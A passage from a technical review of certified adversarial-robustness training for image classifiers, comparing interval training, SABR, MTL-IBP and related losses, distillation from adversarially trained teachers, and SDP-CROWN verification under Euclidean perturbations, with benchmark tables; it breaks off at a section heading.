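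On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, SABR reached 79.24% clean and 62.84% certified accuracy, compared with 66.84% and 52.85% for Shi and colleagues' interval training. At 8/255, SABR's clean accuracy was 52.38%, compared with 48.94% for interval training, but its certified accuracy of 35.13% was only 0.16 points higher.

SABR falls between interval training and adversarial training in its share of unstable neurons, but much closer to interval training. Under interval bounds over the full box at 2/255, 1.2% of neurons were unstable after interval training, 3.7% after SABR and 65.5% after adversarial training. Yet on unaltered images SABR kept 35.9% of neurons active, nearly as many as adversarial training (36.5%) and far more than interval training (26.2%).

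TAPS (Mao and co-workers, 2023) combines interval bounds with attacks on hidden-layer values, and its variant STAPS combines the attacks with SABR's small box. At 2/255, STAPS reached 79.76% clean and 62.98% certified accuracy, slightly better than SABR's original result, but at 8/255 its certified accuracy was half a point lower than SABR's. In *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023) note that STAPS is also more complicated and takes more computation, and they set out to find how simple such a method could be.

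### Expressive losses

Write L_adv for the cross-entropy loss at the point an attack finds, and L_ver for the loss on the interval bounds over the full box. The true worst-case loss lies somewhere between them, and computing it is as hard as verification. De Palma and colleagues call a family of losses L_α, for α between 0 and 1, expressive if

- L_adv ≤ L_α ≤ L_ver for every α;
- L_α changes continuously and increases with α;
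- L₀ = L_adv and L₁ = L_ver.

Setting α = 0 recovers adversarial training, and α = 1 recovers pure interval training. (This α is unrelated to the slopes in β-CROWN.) SABR meets the definition with α = λ. De Palma and colleagues added three simpler examples. If m_adv stands for the margins at the attack point, m_int for the interval bounds on the margins, and ℓ for the cross-entropy loss as a function of the margins, they are:

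CC-IBP: L_α = ℓ( (1 − α) · m_adv + α · m_int )

MTL-IBP: L_α = (1 − α) · L_adv + α · L_ver

Exp-IBP: L_α = L_adv^(1−α) · L_ver^α

CC-IBP averages the margins, MTL-IBP averages the losses, and Exp-IBP averages the logarithms of the losses. Gowal and colleagues had also averaged two losses, but they combined the interval loss with the loss on the unaltered image and changed the weight during training. In the three newer methods, the weight α stays fixed and has to be tuned.

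For a worked case, take an image with one wrong class, a margin of 1 at the attack point and an interval bound of −20. The numbers are invented, but intervals can easily be this loose on a network that has had little interval training. Then

L_adv = log(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.313 and L_ver = log(1 + e²⁰) = 20.0.

With α = 0.01, the MTL-IBP loss is 0.99 × 0.313 + 0.01 × 20.0 = 0.310 + 0.200 = 0.510. The interval term has 1% of the weight but supplies 39% of the loss. The same image gives these values under all three formulas:

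| α | Exp-IBP | CC-IBP | MTL-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.313 | 0.313 | 0.313 |
| 0.01 | 0.327 | 0.374 | 0.510 |
| 0.1 | 0.475 | 1.387 | 2.282 |
| 1 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |

The MTL-IBP loss is never below the CC-IBP or Exp-IBP loss at the same α, so it needs a smaller α to have a similar effect. Consistent with this, De Palma and colleagues found the best trade-offs on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 with an α between 0.001 and 0.01 for MTL-IBP, around 0.01 for CC-IBP and around 0.1 for Exp-IBP. At 8/255 the best α was about 0.5 for all three, since branch and bound helps less at that radius and certification depends more on training.

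All three losses matched or slightly improved on the best earlier results for standard ReLU networks on CIFAR-10. For instance, MTL-IBP reached 80.11% clean and 63.24% certified accuracy at 2/255, and 53.35% and 35.44% at 8/255. On TinyImageNet at 1/255, CC-IBP reached 26.39% certified accuracy, compared with 21.36% for the best published SABR network. Most of this much larger gap came from tuning, since SABR performed about as well as the new losses when De Palma and colleagues tuned it themselves.

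The rest of the training recipe also makes a large difference. Fan and Li had earlier used the MTL-IBP loss with α = 0.5 as a baseline, inside a stage-by-stage procedure like COLT's, and certified 26.22% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255 using interval bounds. De Palma and colleagues certified 34.61% with the same loss, α and type of bound. They attribute part of the difference to the starting weights and penalties of Shi and colleagues, and the rest to the COLT-like procedure.

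Müller and colleagues had attributed SABR's success to its closer approximation of the true worst-case loss. De Palma and colleagues tested this idea on 100 held-out images, using 15 seconds of branch and bound per wrong class to estimate the true loss. The α that gave the best results did not give the closest approximation. Its training loss was higher than the branch-and-bound loss at 2/255 and lower at 8/255. The result at 2/255 is firmer because branch and bound can only overestimate the true loss, so the training loss must have exceeded the true loss by at least as much as it exceeded the branch-and-bound loss.

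### What quick bounds prove and what needs search

Both teams measured how many of the proofs depend on search. Müller and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with λ from 0.0125 to 1 and checked each network with intervals, a CROWN-like bound and a branch-and-bound verifier. At λ = 1, the three methods certified nearly the same share of images. As λ fell, the share that intervals could certify dropped quickly, even though training still used intervals. Certified accuracy under branch and bound rose at first, because the networks were more accurate, and fell only when λ became very small.

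The next table compares certified accuracy under quick bounds (CROWN and similar methods, without splitting) with certified accuracy under full verification. The quick-bound figures for SABR come from networks that Kaulen and colleagues retrained with the published settings, so each SABR row compares two different networks.

| Training and radius | Quick bounds | With branch and bound | Share that needs search |
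|---|---|---|---|
| MTL-IBP, 2/255 | 51.35% | 63.24% | 19% |
| SABR, 2/255 | 46.29% | 62.84% | about 26% |
| MTL-IBP, 8/255 | 34.64% | 35.44% | 2% |
| SABR, 8/255 | 34.47% | 35.13% | about 2% |

At 2/255, search supplies between a fifth and a quarter of the certified accuracy. Intervals alone would certify less than the quick bounds in the table, so an even larger share depends on methods tighter than intervals. At 8/255, search adds almost nothing. MTL-IBP reached 34.61% with intervals alone, which is within one percentage point of its full score.

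At the larger radius, these methods are still mostly interval training, with a better balance between clean and certified accuracy. SortNet, which instead uses an architecture that limits how far the network's outputs can move, had the best result at that radius, with 54.84% clean and 40.39% certified accuracy. At 2/255, SortNet was more than ten points behind MTL-IBP on clean accuracy and six behind on certified accuracy.

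### Retuning the older methods

Each new method in this line was published with its own tuned settings and compared with older methods using scores copied from earlier papers. In *CTBench*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) reimplemented the main methods in one library, with fair training schedules, a common approach to certification and systematic tuning. Nearly all the methods beat their published scores, and the claimed advantages of the recent ones shrank considerably when the older ones were trained and tuned with the same care.

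Kaulen and colleagues then retuned four of the methods. The table gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, on CIFAR-10. For the last column, I use whichever of their two listed settings has the higher certified accuracy.

| Training and radius | Earlier papers | CTBench, 2025 | Kaulen and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals, 2/255 | 66.84 / 52.85 | 67.49 / 55.99 | 69.18 / 55.99 |
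| CROWN-IBP, 2/255 | 71.52 / 53.97 | 67.60 / 57.11 | 76.33 / 60.94 |
| SABR, 2/255 | 79.24 / 62.84 | 77.86 / 63.61 | 80.15 / 64.44 |
| MTL-IBP, 2/255 | 80.11 / 63.24 | 78.82 / 64.41 | 79.87 / 64.54 |
| Intervals, 8/255 | 48.94 / 34.97 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 50.98 / 35.35 |
| CROWN-IBP, 8/255 | 46.29 / 33.38 | 48.25 / 32.59 | 52.47 / 34.41 |
| SABR, 8/255 | 52.38 / 35.13 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 54.93 / 34.96 |
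| MTL-IBP, 8/255 | 53.35 / 35.44 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 54.18 / 35.27 |

At 2/255, MTL-IBP's lead over plain intervals in certified accuracy fell from 10.4 points in the earlier papers to 8.4 in CTBench and 8.6 in the 2026 results, so most of it was real. Its lead over CROWN-IBP fell from 9.3 points to 3.6. CROWN-IBP uses no attacks, yet its certified accuracy is now seven points higher than in 2019, and its clean accuracy almost five points higher. Better settings explain only part of this gain, because the 2019 network also had a different architecture and a longer training schedule, and lacked Shi and colleagues' improvements.

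At 8/255, the four methods' certified accuracies are now within a percentage point of each other, with plain intervals slightly ahead. The newer methods still have higher clean accuracy than plain intervals, by about three or four points.

CTBench did not settle how to weigh certified accuracy against clean accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues object that it tuned each method towards a single trade-off, which often favoured certified accuracy. For SABR and MTL-IBP at 2/255, CTBench's networks had about one point more certified accuracy than the original ones but over one point less clean accuracy, so the choice between them is a matter of preference.

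### Fronts of clean against certified accuracy

Kaulen and colleagues avoided the choice by looking for each method's whole Pareto front. For each method on each benchmark, they ran three automated searches with different random seeds and 100 trials each, for a total of 300 training runs. The searches varied the weight of the interval loss, the learning rate, the training radius, the warm-up length, the attack strength and several other settings. Each search ranked its trials using bounds that are quick to compute. The researchers then used α,β-CROWN to check the networks on the front, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

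At 2/255, every network on the combined front was trained with SABR or MTL-IBP. SABR tends to lead at high clean accuracy, with one network at 81.96% clean and 64.11% certified accuracy, while MTL-IBP reaches the highest certified accuracy by a small margin. The difference is clearer on TinyImageNet at 1/255, where one SABR network has 42.10% clean and 27.42% certified accuracy, and one MTL-IBP network has 39.75% clean and 30.67% certified accuracy.

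All four methods contribute to the front at 8/255. Kaulen and colleagues report that plain intervals and CROWN-IBP do best where clean accuracy is high, and SABR and MTL-IBP where certified accuracy is high. But among the individual settings they list, plain intervals have the highest certified accuracy, and a SABR network with 56.06% clean and 34.26% certified accuracy beats a CROWN-IBP network with 55.11% and 33.77% on both counts. They list only two settings per method, so the full fronts may look different. Retraining the same setting with other random seeds also gave standard deviations of up to half a percentage point, so I would not read much into the order of the methods at this radius. The older methods are competitive there, and certified accuracy has barely changed since 2021.

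Ranking the trials by quick bounds probably worked better at 8/255 than at 2/255. At 8/255, the networks on each front ranked similarly under quick bounds and full verification, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 1. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, the correlation was only 0.33 over ten networks, so the search may have missed MTL-IBP settings that would have done well under branch and bound. Kaulen and colleagues could not check this because they ran the full verifier only on networks that were already on the front.

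### Tuning on test images, and shorter time limits

Müller, De Palma, Kaulen and their colleagues all report results on standard test sets. De Palma's and Kaulen's teams say they followed the field's habit of choosing settings on those same test images, so a setting can win partly because it happens to suit those images. Kaulen and colleagues measured the effect on CIFAR-10 by repeating the search with a fifth of the training images set aside for tuning. The resulting fronts were worse than the originals everywhere at 2/255 and almost everywhere at 8/255. They conclude that earlier papers substantially overestimated how well certified training generalises. Some of the drop may instead come from having fewer images to train on, unless the final networks were retrained on all of them.

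The inflation affects published certified-training scores in general, including those in the table above. It matters for any comparison with adversarially trained networks, whose developers did not choose settings based on certified accuracy on the test set.

The long time limit mattered less. Cutting it from 1,000 seconds to 100 lowered certified accuracy somewhat, but the CIFAR-10 fronts kept mostly the same settings. Total verification time at 2/255 fell from 1,311 hours to 208 for MTL-IBP and from 1,585 to 227 for SABR. Kaulen and colleagues describe this as a more than tenfold saving, but the hours they report amount to a six- to sevenfold one. TinyImageNet needed a limit of about 250 seconds.

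From this they argue that certified training should aim for networks that take little compute to verify, instead of using ever longer time limits to prove a few more images robust. That is hard to dispute at 8/255, where search adds less than a point of certified accuracy. At 2/255, however, giving up search altogether would lower MTL-IBP's certified accuracy by about 12 points with its published settings, and even a 100-second limit means running branch and bound on a data-centre graphics card.

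## A direct comparison: adversarially trained teachers and certified students

Most of the comparisons so far have set one team's adversarially trained network against another team's certified one, with different network sizes, test images and verifiers. De Palma trained both kinds with the same architecture and ran branch and bound on both. The comparison was a by-product of trying to improve certified training by making the certified network imitate the adversarially trained one.

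### Imitating a teacher's features

Knowledge distillation trains a student network to imitate a teacher network whose weights stay fixed. Developers usually use it to compress a large model into a small one. In De Palma's experiments, both networks are the same size, and the teacher has had only adversarial training. The student should gain some of the teacher's accuracy, while interval bounds in its loss keep its robustness provable.

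The student imitates the teacher's features, meaning the outputs of its last hidden layer. Let tᵢ be the teacher's i-th feature on the unaltered image. Ideally the student's features would stay close to these values throughout the perturbation box, but computing the largest distance exactly is as hard as verification. De Palma therefore mixes an attack with interval bounds, as in the expressive losses of the previous section. Let aᵢ be the student's feature at the point an attack finds, and let lᵢ and uᵢ be its interval limits over the whole box. The mixed limits are

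loᵢ = (1 − α)·aᵢ + α·lᵢ and hiᵢ = (1 − α)·aᵢ + α·uᵢ,

and the distillation term is

D(α) = Σ max{ (loᵢ − tᵢ)², (hiᵢ − tᵢ)² }, summed over all features.

For example, suppose a teacher's feature is 1, the student's is 0.8 under attack, and the student's interval runs from 0 to 3. At α = 0, only the attack counts, and the feature adds 0.2² = 0.04 to D. At α = 0.01, the mixed limits are 0.792 and 0.822, and the feature adds 0.043. At α = 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 1.9, and the feature adds 0.81, mostly because the interval is wide. A large α therefore trains the student to narrow its intervals around the teacher's features, while a small α mainly trains it to match those features under attack.

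The full loss, called CC-Dist, adds this term to CC-IBP, which averages the margins at the attack point with the interval bounds on the margins:

CC-Dist loss = CC-IBP loss(α) + β·D(α).

Both parts use the same α, which is 0.01 on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255. The weight β is 5 divided by the number of features (512 on most of the test sets). Because the last layer is only a weighted sum, the averaged margins in CC-IBP can be computed from the same mixed limits that appear in D.

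The teacher has to be robust, though its robustness does not have to be provable. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, replacing it with a normally trained teacher left the student's clean accuracy almost unchanged but lowered its certified accuracy from 64.60% to 62.52%, which is below the 63.50% that CC-IBP reached without a teacher.

### Both networks under the same verifier

All the networks in the main experiment use CNN-7, the standard seven-layer convolutional network. De Palma trained the teachers on 10-step PGD attacks and added an ℓ1 penalty on large weights. The verifier, the OVAL group's branch-and-bound program, used bounds like those of α,β-CROWN and ran for at most 600 seconds per image. Attack accuracy comes from AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks.

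Verifying the teachers takes so long that De Palma checked only the first 500 test images of each dataset. At 2/255, about 72% of images withstand the attacks but are not proved robust. If each such image used the full 600-second limit, verifying the teacher on the complete CIFAR-10 test set would take about 1,200 hours, compared with De Palma's estimate of 30 hours for the student. The teacher trains faster, taking 37 minutes compared with four and a half hours for the student.

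The table divides each network's loss into demonstrated vulnerability and missing proof, as in the first section. "ImageNet64" is ImageNet with its images shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels. Clean and attack accuracy are measured on the whole test set, but certified accuracy is measured on only the first 500 images.

| Test set and ε | Network | Clean | Attack | Certified | Clean − attack | Attack − certified |
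|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Teacher | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% | 15.0 | 72.1 |
| | Student | 81.55% | 70.71% | 64.4% | 10.8 | 6.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Teacher | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% | 36.5 | 41.6 |
| | Student | 55.13% | 36.80% | 35.8% | 18.3 | 1.0 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Teacher | 47.18% | 34.17% | 17.4% | 13.0 | 16.8 |
| | Student | 43.78% | 32.30% | 32.6% | 11.5 | −0.3 |
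| ImageNet64, 1/255 | Teacher | 40.30% | 25.34% | 0.0% | 15.0 | 25.3 |
| | Student | 28.17% | 17.87% | 5.6% | 10.3 | 12.3 |

The −0.3 for the TinyImageNet student is possible only because the figures don't all come from the same images. De Palma also verified the students on the full test sets, where certified accuracy is 64.60% and 35.52% on CIFAR-10, 27.88% on TinyImageNet and 13.96% on ImageNet64. Only the CIFAR-10 results are close to those for 500 images. On the full test sets, the students' unproved shares are 6.1, 1.3, 4.4 and 3.9 points. A random sample of 500 ImageNet64 images would almost never give 5.6% when the full set gives 13.96%, so the first 500 images must be harder than the rest. The last column is therefore reliable to within a few points for CIFAR-10 but only a rough guide for the other two datasets.

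At 2/255, the student's accuracy is 6.7 points lower than the teacher's on clean images and 2.6 points lower under attack, but the verifier proves 322 of the 500 images robust for the student and only six for the teacher. At 8/255, the student's clean accuracy is 23 points lower. In DeepMind's 2018 experiment, clean accuracy was 14 and 30 points lower with interval training than with adversarial training at these two radii. Eight years of work have therefore halved the gap at the smaller radius and reduced it by about a quarter at the larger one.

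Nobody knows which network is more robust, because the teacher's true robust accuracy at 2/255 could be anywhere from about 1% to 73%, while the student's is between 65% and 71%. A perfect verifier might prove the teacher robust on more images than the student, or it might find attacks that AutoAttack missed.

### Why 46.5% on one network and 1.2% on another

β-CROWN certified 46.5% of images on CNN-B-Adv, which also had only adversarial training and faced the same test radius. De Palma's teacher reached 1.2% with similar bounds and a later program. The two networks differ in several ways.

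| | CNN-B-Adv | De Palma's teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 80.3% | 88.23% |
| Attack accuracy | 65.0% (PGD) | 73.26% (AutoAttack) |
| Parameters | about 2 million | about 17 million |
| Layers of ReLUs | 3 | 6 |
| Training radius | 2.2/255 | presumably 2/255 |
| Penalty on large weights | presumably none | ℓ1 |
| Time limit per image | presumably 180 s | 600 s |
| Images verified | 200 | 500 |

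The time limit cannot explain the result, because the teacher had more time than the student. The choice of program is a more plausible explanation. De Palma found that starting the search with looser neuron ranges, which are faster to compute, works better on adversarially trained networks, but used this setting only for the TinyImageNet and ImageNet64 teachers. The CIFAR-10 teachers might therefore have scored somewhat higher with it.

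A second team's result makes it unlikely that the program accounts for most of the difference. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, trained students from similar CNN-7 teachers and verified with α,β-CROWN. Their CIFAR-10 teacher at 2/255 had 88.67% clean accuracy, but α,β-CROWN could not prove it robust on any of the first ten images, with up to 1,000 seconds for each. Ten images is a very small sample, but if the true share of provable images were 46.5%, ten failures in a row would happen only about once in 500 tries.

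Size and depth are the best-supported explanations for the 45-point difference. In the experiments on Dathathri and colleagues' networks, both SDP-FO and β-CROWN left more images undecided on CNN-B-Adv than on the smaller CNN-A networks. The teacher has roughly eight times as many parameters as CNN-B-Adv and twice as many ReLU layers, and relaxation errors compound from layer to layer. But no one has trained both architectures in the same way and run the same verifier on both, so nobody can say how much of the difference comes from size.

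Larger networks are probably harder to verify because they have more unstable neurons, and branch and bound has time to split only a small fraction of them. On the OVAL benchmark, β-CROWN averaged 208,000 branches per property, enough to try every on/off pattern of about 17 neurons. Each additional neuron that the verifier has to split in every branch doubles the work, so a somewhat looser initial bound can make nearly every proof time out. Raising the time limit from 180 to 600 seconds allows fewer than two more such neurons. This would explain why the score collapsed instead of falling gradually.

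The mechanism is well established, but applying it to these two networks is conjecture, because neither De Palma nor Wang and colleagues report how many of their neurons were unstable. The closest measurement comes from Müller and colleagues, who found that 65.5% of neurons were unstable in another adversarially trained network at 2/255.

The difference in training radius can have contributed only a little, because the radii differ by about a tenth, and doubling the radius for CNN-B raised β-CROWN's score from 46.5% to 54.0%. Regularisation should have favoured the teacher. Dathathri and colleagues describe a smaller network from the same experiments as adversarially trained with no additional regularisation, while De Palma's teacher was trained with an ℓ1 penalty, which Xiao and colleagues had found made a small MNIST network far easier to verify. The teacher also started from weights that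 Shi and colleagues designed to keep intervals narrow.

The role of clean accuracy is less clear. Among Dathathri and colleagues' networks, the variants with lower clean accuracy were usually easier to verify, and the teacher is eight points more accurate than CNN-B-Adv. Extra capacity and weaker constraints probably both raise accuracy and make a network harder to verify, since high accuracy does not itself loosen a bound.

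De Palma has published sample teachers and the training code, so another team could settle much of this by training CNN-B with the same recipe and verifying both networks with the same program.

### A teacher that is partly provable

The TinyImageNet teacher does not fit the pattern. It has the same architecture as the other teachers and its loss contains no bounds, yet the verifier proved it robust on 87 of 500 images, a little over half as many as for the student.

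The small radius of 1/255 may help explain why the verifier succeeded on the TinyImageNet teacher, since a smaller box leaves fewer neurons unstable, but it is probably not the whole explanation. At the same radius and image size, the verifier proved none of the 500 images for the ImageNet64 teacher. Those images are harder, which explains part of the difference, but the verifier still proved 28 of them for the ImageNet64 student. If the ImageNet64 teacher were as provable relative to its student as the TinyImageNet teacher was, the verifier should have proved about 15.

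The difference in training settings is a more likely cause. De Palma trained the TinyImageNet teacher for 100 epochs with an ℓ1 coefficient of 5 × 10⁻⁵. The ImageNet64 teacher was trained with a tenth of that coefficient and the CIFAR-10 teacher at 2/255 with a fifth, both for 30 epochs. A stronger ℓ1 penalty drives more weights towards zero, which tends to narrow the neuron ranges. The longer schedule applies the penalty over more passes through the data, although each pass through ImageNet64 has almost 13 times as many training images as one through TinyImageNet.

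De Palma offers no explanation, and the experiment changes too many things at once to confirm this one. The ImageNet64 task also has 1,000 classes instead of 200, so the verifier has to rule out five times as many wrong answers per image. None of the first ten images was proved for Melis and colleagues' own TinyImageNet teacher. That is only weak evidence against a true rate of 17.4%, because ten failures in a row would still happen about 15% of the time at that rate, and their teacher was trained differently.

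De Palma tried several ℓ1 weights and training lengths for the teachers and kept those that produced the best students. Verifying the rejected TinyImageNet teachers would show whether provability rises with the ℓ1 weight.

### How much distillation adds

To measure the effect of the teacher, De Palma used the same code to train CC-Dist and plain CC-IBP six times each. The table gives averages with 95% confidence intervals. The last column shows what fraction of the gap in clean accuracy between CC-IBP and the teacher was closed by distillation.

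| Test set and ε | Clean, CC-IBP | Clean, CC-Dist | Certified, CC-IBP | Certified, CC-Dist | Difference closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.83 ± 0.29% | 81.59 ± 0.15% | 63.51 ± 0.25% | 64.43 ± 0.24% | 21% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.13 ± 0.32% | 55.18 ± 0.25% | 34.89 ± 0.39% | 35.05 ± 0.50% | 4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.31 ± 0.40% | 43.86 ± 0.21% | 26.45 ± 0.24% | 27.61 ± 0.21% | 43% |
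| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 26.41 ± 0.95% | 28.62 ± 0.94% | 13.56 ± 0.15% | 14.12 ± 0.19% | 16% |

The intervals do not overlap in any of these comparisons except certified accuracy at 8/255. Distillation therefore gives a real but modest improvement, and at the larger CIFAR-10 radius the gap between student and teacher barely narrows. De Palma suggests that the method helps more where teacher and student are already similar, and suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limits at 8/255.

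Adding a matching term to SABR, MTL-IBP and IBP-R also raised their clean accuracy at 2/255 by 1.4 to 1.8 points over four runs, but certified accuracy clearly improved only for MTL-IBP.

These confidence intervals cover only the randomness of training. De Palma again tuned on the test images, and the choice of teacher gave CC-Dist extra settings to tune. Careful tuning without a teacher can also do about as well on CIFAR-10. Kaulen and colleagues' SABR network, with 81.96% clean and 64.11% certified accuracy at 2/255, nearly matches the CC-Dist average.

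The students also become harder to verify as they become more like their teachers. At 2/255, De Palma estimates that verifying the CC-Dist network on the whole test set takes 30 hours, compared with 20 for CC-IBP. Raising β beyond the chosen value at this setting kept improving clean and attack accuracy but lowered certified accuracy.

### Matching probabilities at the attack point

Melis and colleagues use the teacher in a simpler way. Their method, AD-CERT, leaves the interval loss alone and changes only the adversarial part of the training loss. Let P_t(x) be the teacher's class probabilities on the unaltered image and P_s(x_adv) the student's at the attack point. The loss is

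(1 − α) · KL( P_t(x) ‖ P_s(x_adv) ) + α · interval loss,

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. This is MTL-IBP with the teacher's probabilities in place of the correct label.

The change gives the student a finite target margin. Ordinary adversarial training can always reduce its loss by increasing the margin of the correct class. But if the teacher assigns 80% to the correct class and 10% to a rival, the best margin between them is log(0.8/0.1), or about 2.1. Melis and colleagues argue that this makes the adversarial part of the loss smoother.

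On CIFAR-10, AD-CERT reached 79.21% clean and 65.08% certified accuracy at 2/255, and 53.69% and 35.84% at 8/255. On TinyImageNet, it reached 40.06% and 28.19%. Its certified accuracy was 0.3 to 0.5 points higher than that of De Palma's published CC-Dist networks, and its clean accuracy was 1.4 to 3.7 points lower. Kaulen and colleagues' MTL-IBP network for TinyImageNet, trained without a teacher, has a higher certified accuracy of 30.67% with nearly the same clean accuracy, although Melis and colleagues describe AD-CERT's certified accuracy as the best for ReLU networks.

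A rerun of both methods with the same teachers and settings appears to favour AD-CERT much more strongly. At 2/255, AD-CERT certified 65.20% of images and CC-Dist 59.80%. Most of this 5.4-point lead comes from CC-Dist scoring almost five points lower than in De Palma's own experiments. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not tune CC-Dist or its teacher separately, and that doing so might narrow the gap.

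De Palma had also tried matching the networks' final outputs, which gave worse results than matching features. But in that version the teacher's outputs were the target for a mixture of attack margins and interval bounds. AD-CERT matches outputs only at the attack point, so the two findings do not contradict each other.

On MNIST, AD-CERT produces a certifiable student with little loss of accuracy. At ε = 0.3, the teacher had 99.43% clean accuracy and 93.83% accuracy under attack, but α,β-CROWN did not prove it robust on any of the ten images checked. The student's clean accuracy was 98.85%, about 0.6 points lower, and its certified accuracy was 93.98%, slightly higher than the teacher's accuracy under attack.

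### Teachers selected for their students

De Palma compared teachers and students using one architecture, images of at most 64 × 64 pixels, and one verification program. Distillation still helped in two further tests, one with a residual network and one with tanh activations. But the OVAL program supports neither, so De Palma checked those students with CROWN alone and did not report certified accuracy for their teachers.

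De Palma also selected the teachers for the students they produced, not for how many images a verifier could certify. Someone who planned to verify after training might accept a smaller network, a stronger ℓ1 penalty or a larger training radius. CNN-B-Adv-4, for example, was trained with a doubled radius, and BICCOS certified 62.0% of images on it. The 1.2% figure comes from a large network trained for accuracy and resistance to attack, so it probably understates what adversarial training can achieve when developers also aim for verifiability. De Palma's student still beats CNN-B-Adv-4 by almost ten points in clean accuracy and by between two and three points in certified accuracy.

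## Euclidean perturbations: constrained, ordinary and smoothed networks

The comparisons so far limit the change to each pixel separately. The other common choice limits the total squared change, so the perturbation set around an image x is a ball:

B(x) = { x′ : Σ (x′ᵢ − xᵢ)² ≤ ρ² }.

An attacker can concentrate this allowance on a few pixel values or spread it over many. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) calculates that a radius of 1 is enough to change one value by the full 255 brightness steps, ten values by 80 steps each, or 1,000 values by 8 steps each. Researchers also commonly use Euclidean balls for the hidden variables of generators like the ones in the first section.

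### Why boxes fit a ball badly

The smallest box around a ball of radius ρ lets every pixel value change by up to ρ. In n dimensions its corners are √n · ρ from the centre, which is about 55ρ for CIFAR-10. A verifier that replaced a ball of radius 32/255 with its box would have to prove robustness at ε = 32/255, four times the larger of the two usual ℓ∞ radii for CIFAR-10.

Bound propagation can avoid replacing the ball with a box at the input, because the minimum of a linear expression over a ball has a simple formula. The bounds become loose in the hidden layers, where the separate neuron ranges form a box even though no input in the ball can push all the neurons to their limits at once.

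The example network shows the effect. Let x₁ and x₂ range over a disc of radius ρ, with z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂ as before. Since ReLU(z) = (z + |z|)/2, the two hidden outputs add up to

x₁ + (|z₁| + |z₂|)/2.

Each z lies between −√2ρ and √2ρ, so the separate ranges allow a sum of up to (1 + √2)ρ. But z₁² + z₂² = 2(x₁² + x₂²) ≤ 2ρ², which implies |z₁| + |z₂| ≤ 2ρ. The sum of the outputs is therefore at most 2ρ, and this bound is exact. At ρ = 1.1, the separate ranges give a lower bound of −0.16 on the margin, which doesn't prove robustness, while the constraint on the squares gives a lower bound of 0.3.

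### SDP-CROWN and networks with a limited Lipschitz constant

*SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) built this reasoning into bound propagation. It drops the full semidefinite relaxation's table of products and keeps only the constraint that each layer's inputs lie in a ball, which adds one multiplier per layer. It takes the slopes from α-CROWN (CROWN with optimised slopes) and recomputes only the constant term.

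Suppose the ReLU outputs have weights cᵢ in the margin, the linear bound has slopes gᵢ, and the ball has radius R and is centred at zero. With vᵢ = min(cᵢ − gᵢ, gᵢ, 0), the two bounds are

- over the box: Σ cᵢ ReLU(zᵢ) ≥ Σ gᵢzᵢ − R Σ |vᵢ|;
- over the ball: Σ cᵢ ReLU(zᵢ) ≥ Σ gᵢzᵢ − R √(Σ vᵢ²).

The constant over the ball can be up to √n times smaller. In the example network, R = √2ρ, both weights are −1 and both slopes are −½, which gives the two bounds calculated above. Chiu and colleagues prove that the ball's constant is the best possible for a single ReLU layer and a ball centred at zero. For other centres and deeper networks, they rely on experiments.

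The verifier also needs a ball for every later layer. It multiplies the radius by each weight matrix's spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. ReLUs never increase distances, so the product of all the spectral norms is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, the maximum rate at which the outputs can change as the input moves. If the product is large, the balls become too large to be useful.

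Chiu and colleagues therefore retrained all nine of their test networks to keep it small. In a procedure similar to the distillation in the previous section, they first trained a network normally, then trained a new one from scratch to match its output probabilities, with the spectral norm added to the loss. They aimed for a Lipschitz constant of 1, and the products for the finished networks range from 0.79 to 5.13.

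This is a mild form of training for provability. A small Lipschitz constant alone is enough to prove robustness. If the constant is 1, moving the image by ρ changes any margin by at most √2ρ, so at ρ = 24/255 every correctly classified image with a margin above 0.133 is safe. But the penalty applies to the whole network. Unlike certified training, it includes no worst-case margin for any particular image and does not require narrow intervals.

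The loss of accuracy was substantial. On the first 200 test images, the retrained networks had between 79% and 89.5% clean accuracy on MNIST, where interval training reaches about 98%, and between 51% and 74% on CIFAR-10. The table shows five of the nine networks, with average seconds per image in brackets. "Norms alone" means a proof from the product of spectral norms. This product is computed once for the whole network, in about a second or less.

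| Network | ρ | Clean | Attack | Norms alone | β-CROWN | SDP-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 1.0 | 79% | 54% | 29% | 36% (302) | 32.5% (2.5) |
| MNIST, ConvSmall | 0.3 | 87.5% | 84.5% | 77.5% | 16% (257) | 81.5% (12) |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A | 24/255 | 62% | 55.5% | 39% | 20% (201) | 49% (12) |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B | 24/255 | 66% | 59.5% | 33% | 3% (193) | 49.5% (16) |
| CIFAR-10, ConvLarge | 8/255 | 74% | 72.5% | 47.5% | 5% (289) | 63.5% (73) |

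On eight of the nine networks, multiplying the spectral norms certified more images than branch and bound did with a 300-second limit, and SDP-CROWN certified more than either. ConvLarge has about 65,000 neurons, far too many for a full semidefinite relaxation.

The exception is the fully connected network, which has fewer than 1,000 neurons. There, branch and bound with cutting planes reached 41%, and a full semidefinite relaxation reached 53%, one point below attack accuracy. The full relaxation took about 18 minutes per image. Because SDP-CROWN uses a single ball per layer, it proves about 20 points less than the full relaxation.

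### Networks without the constraint

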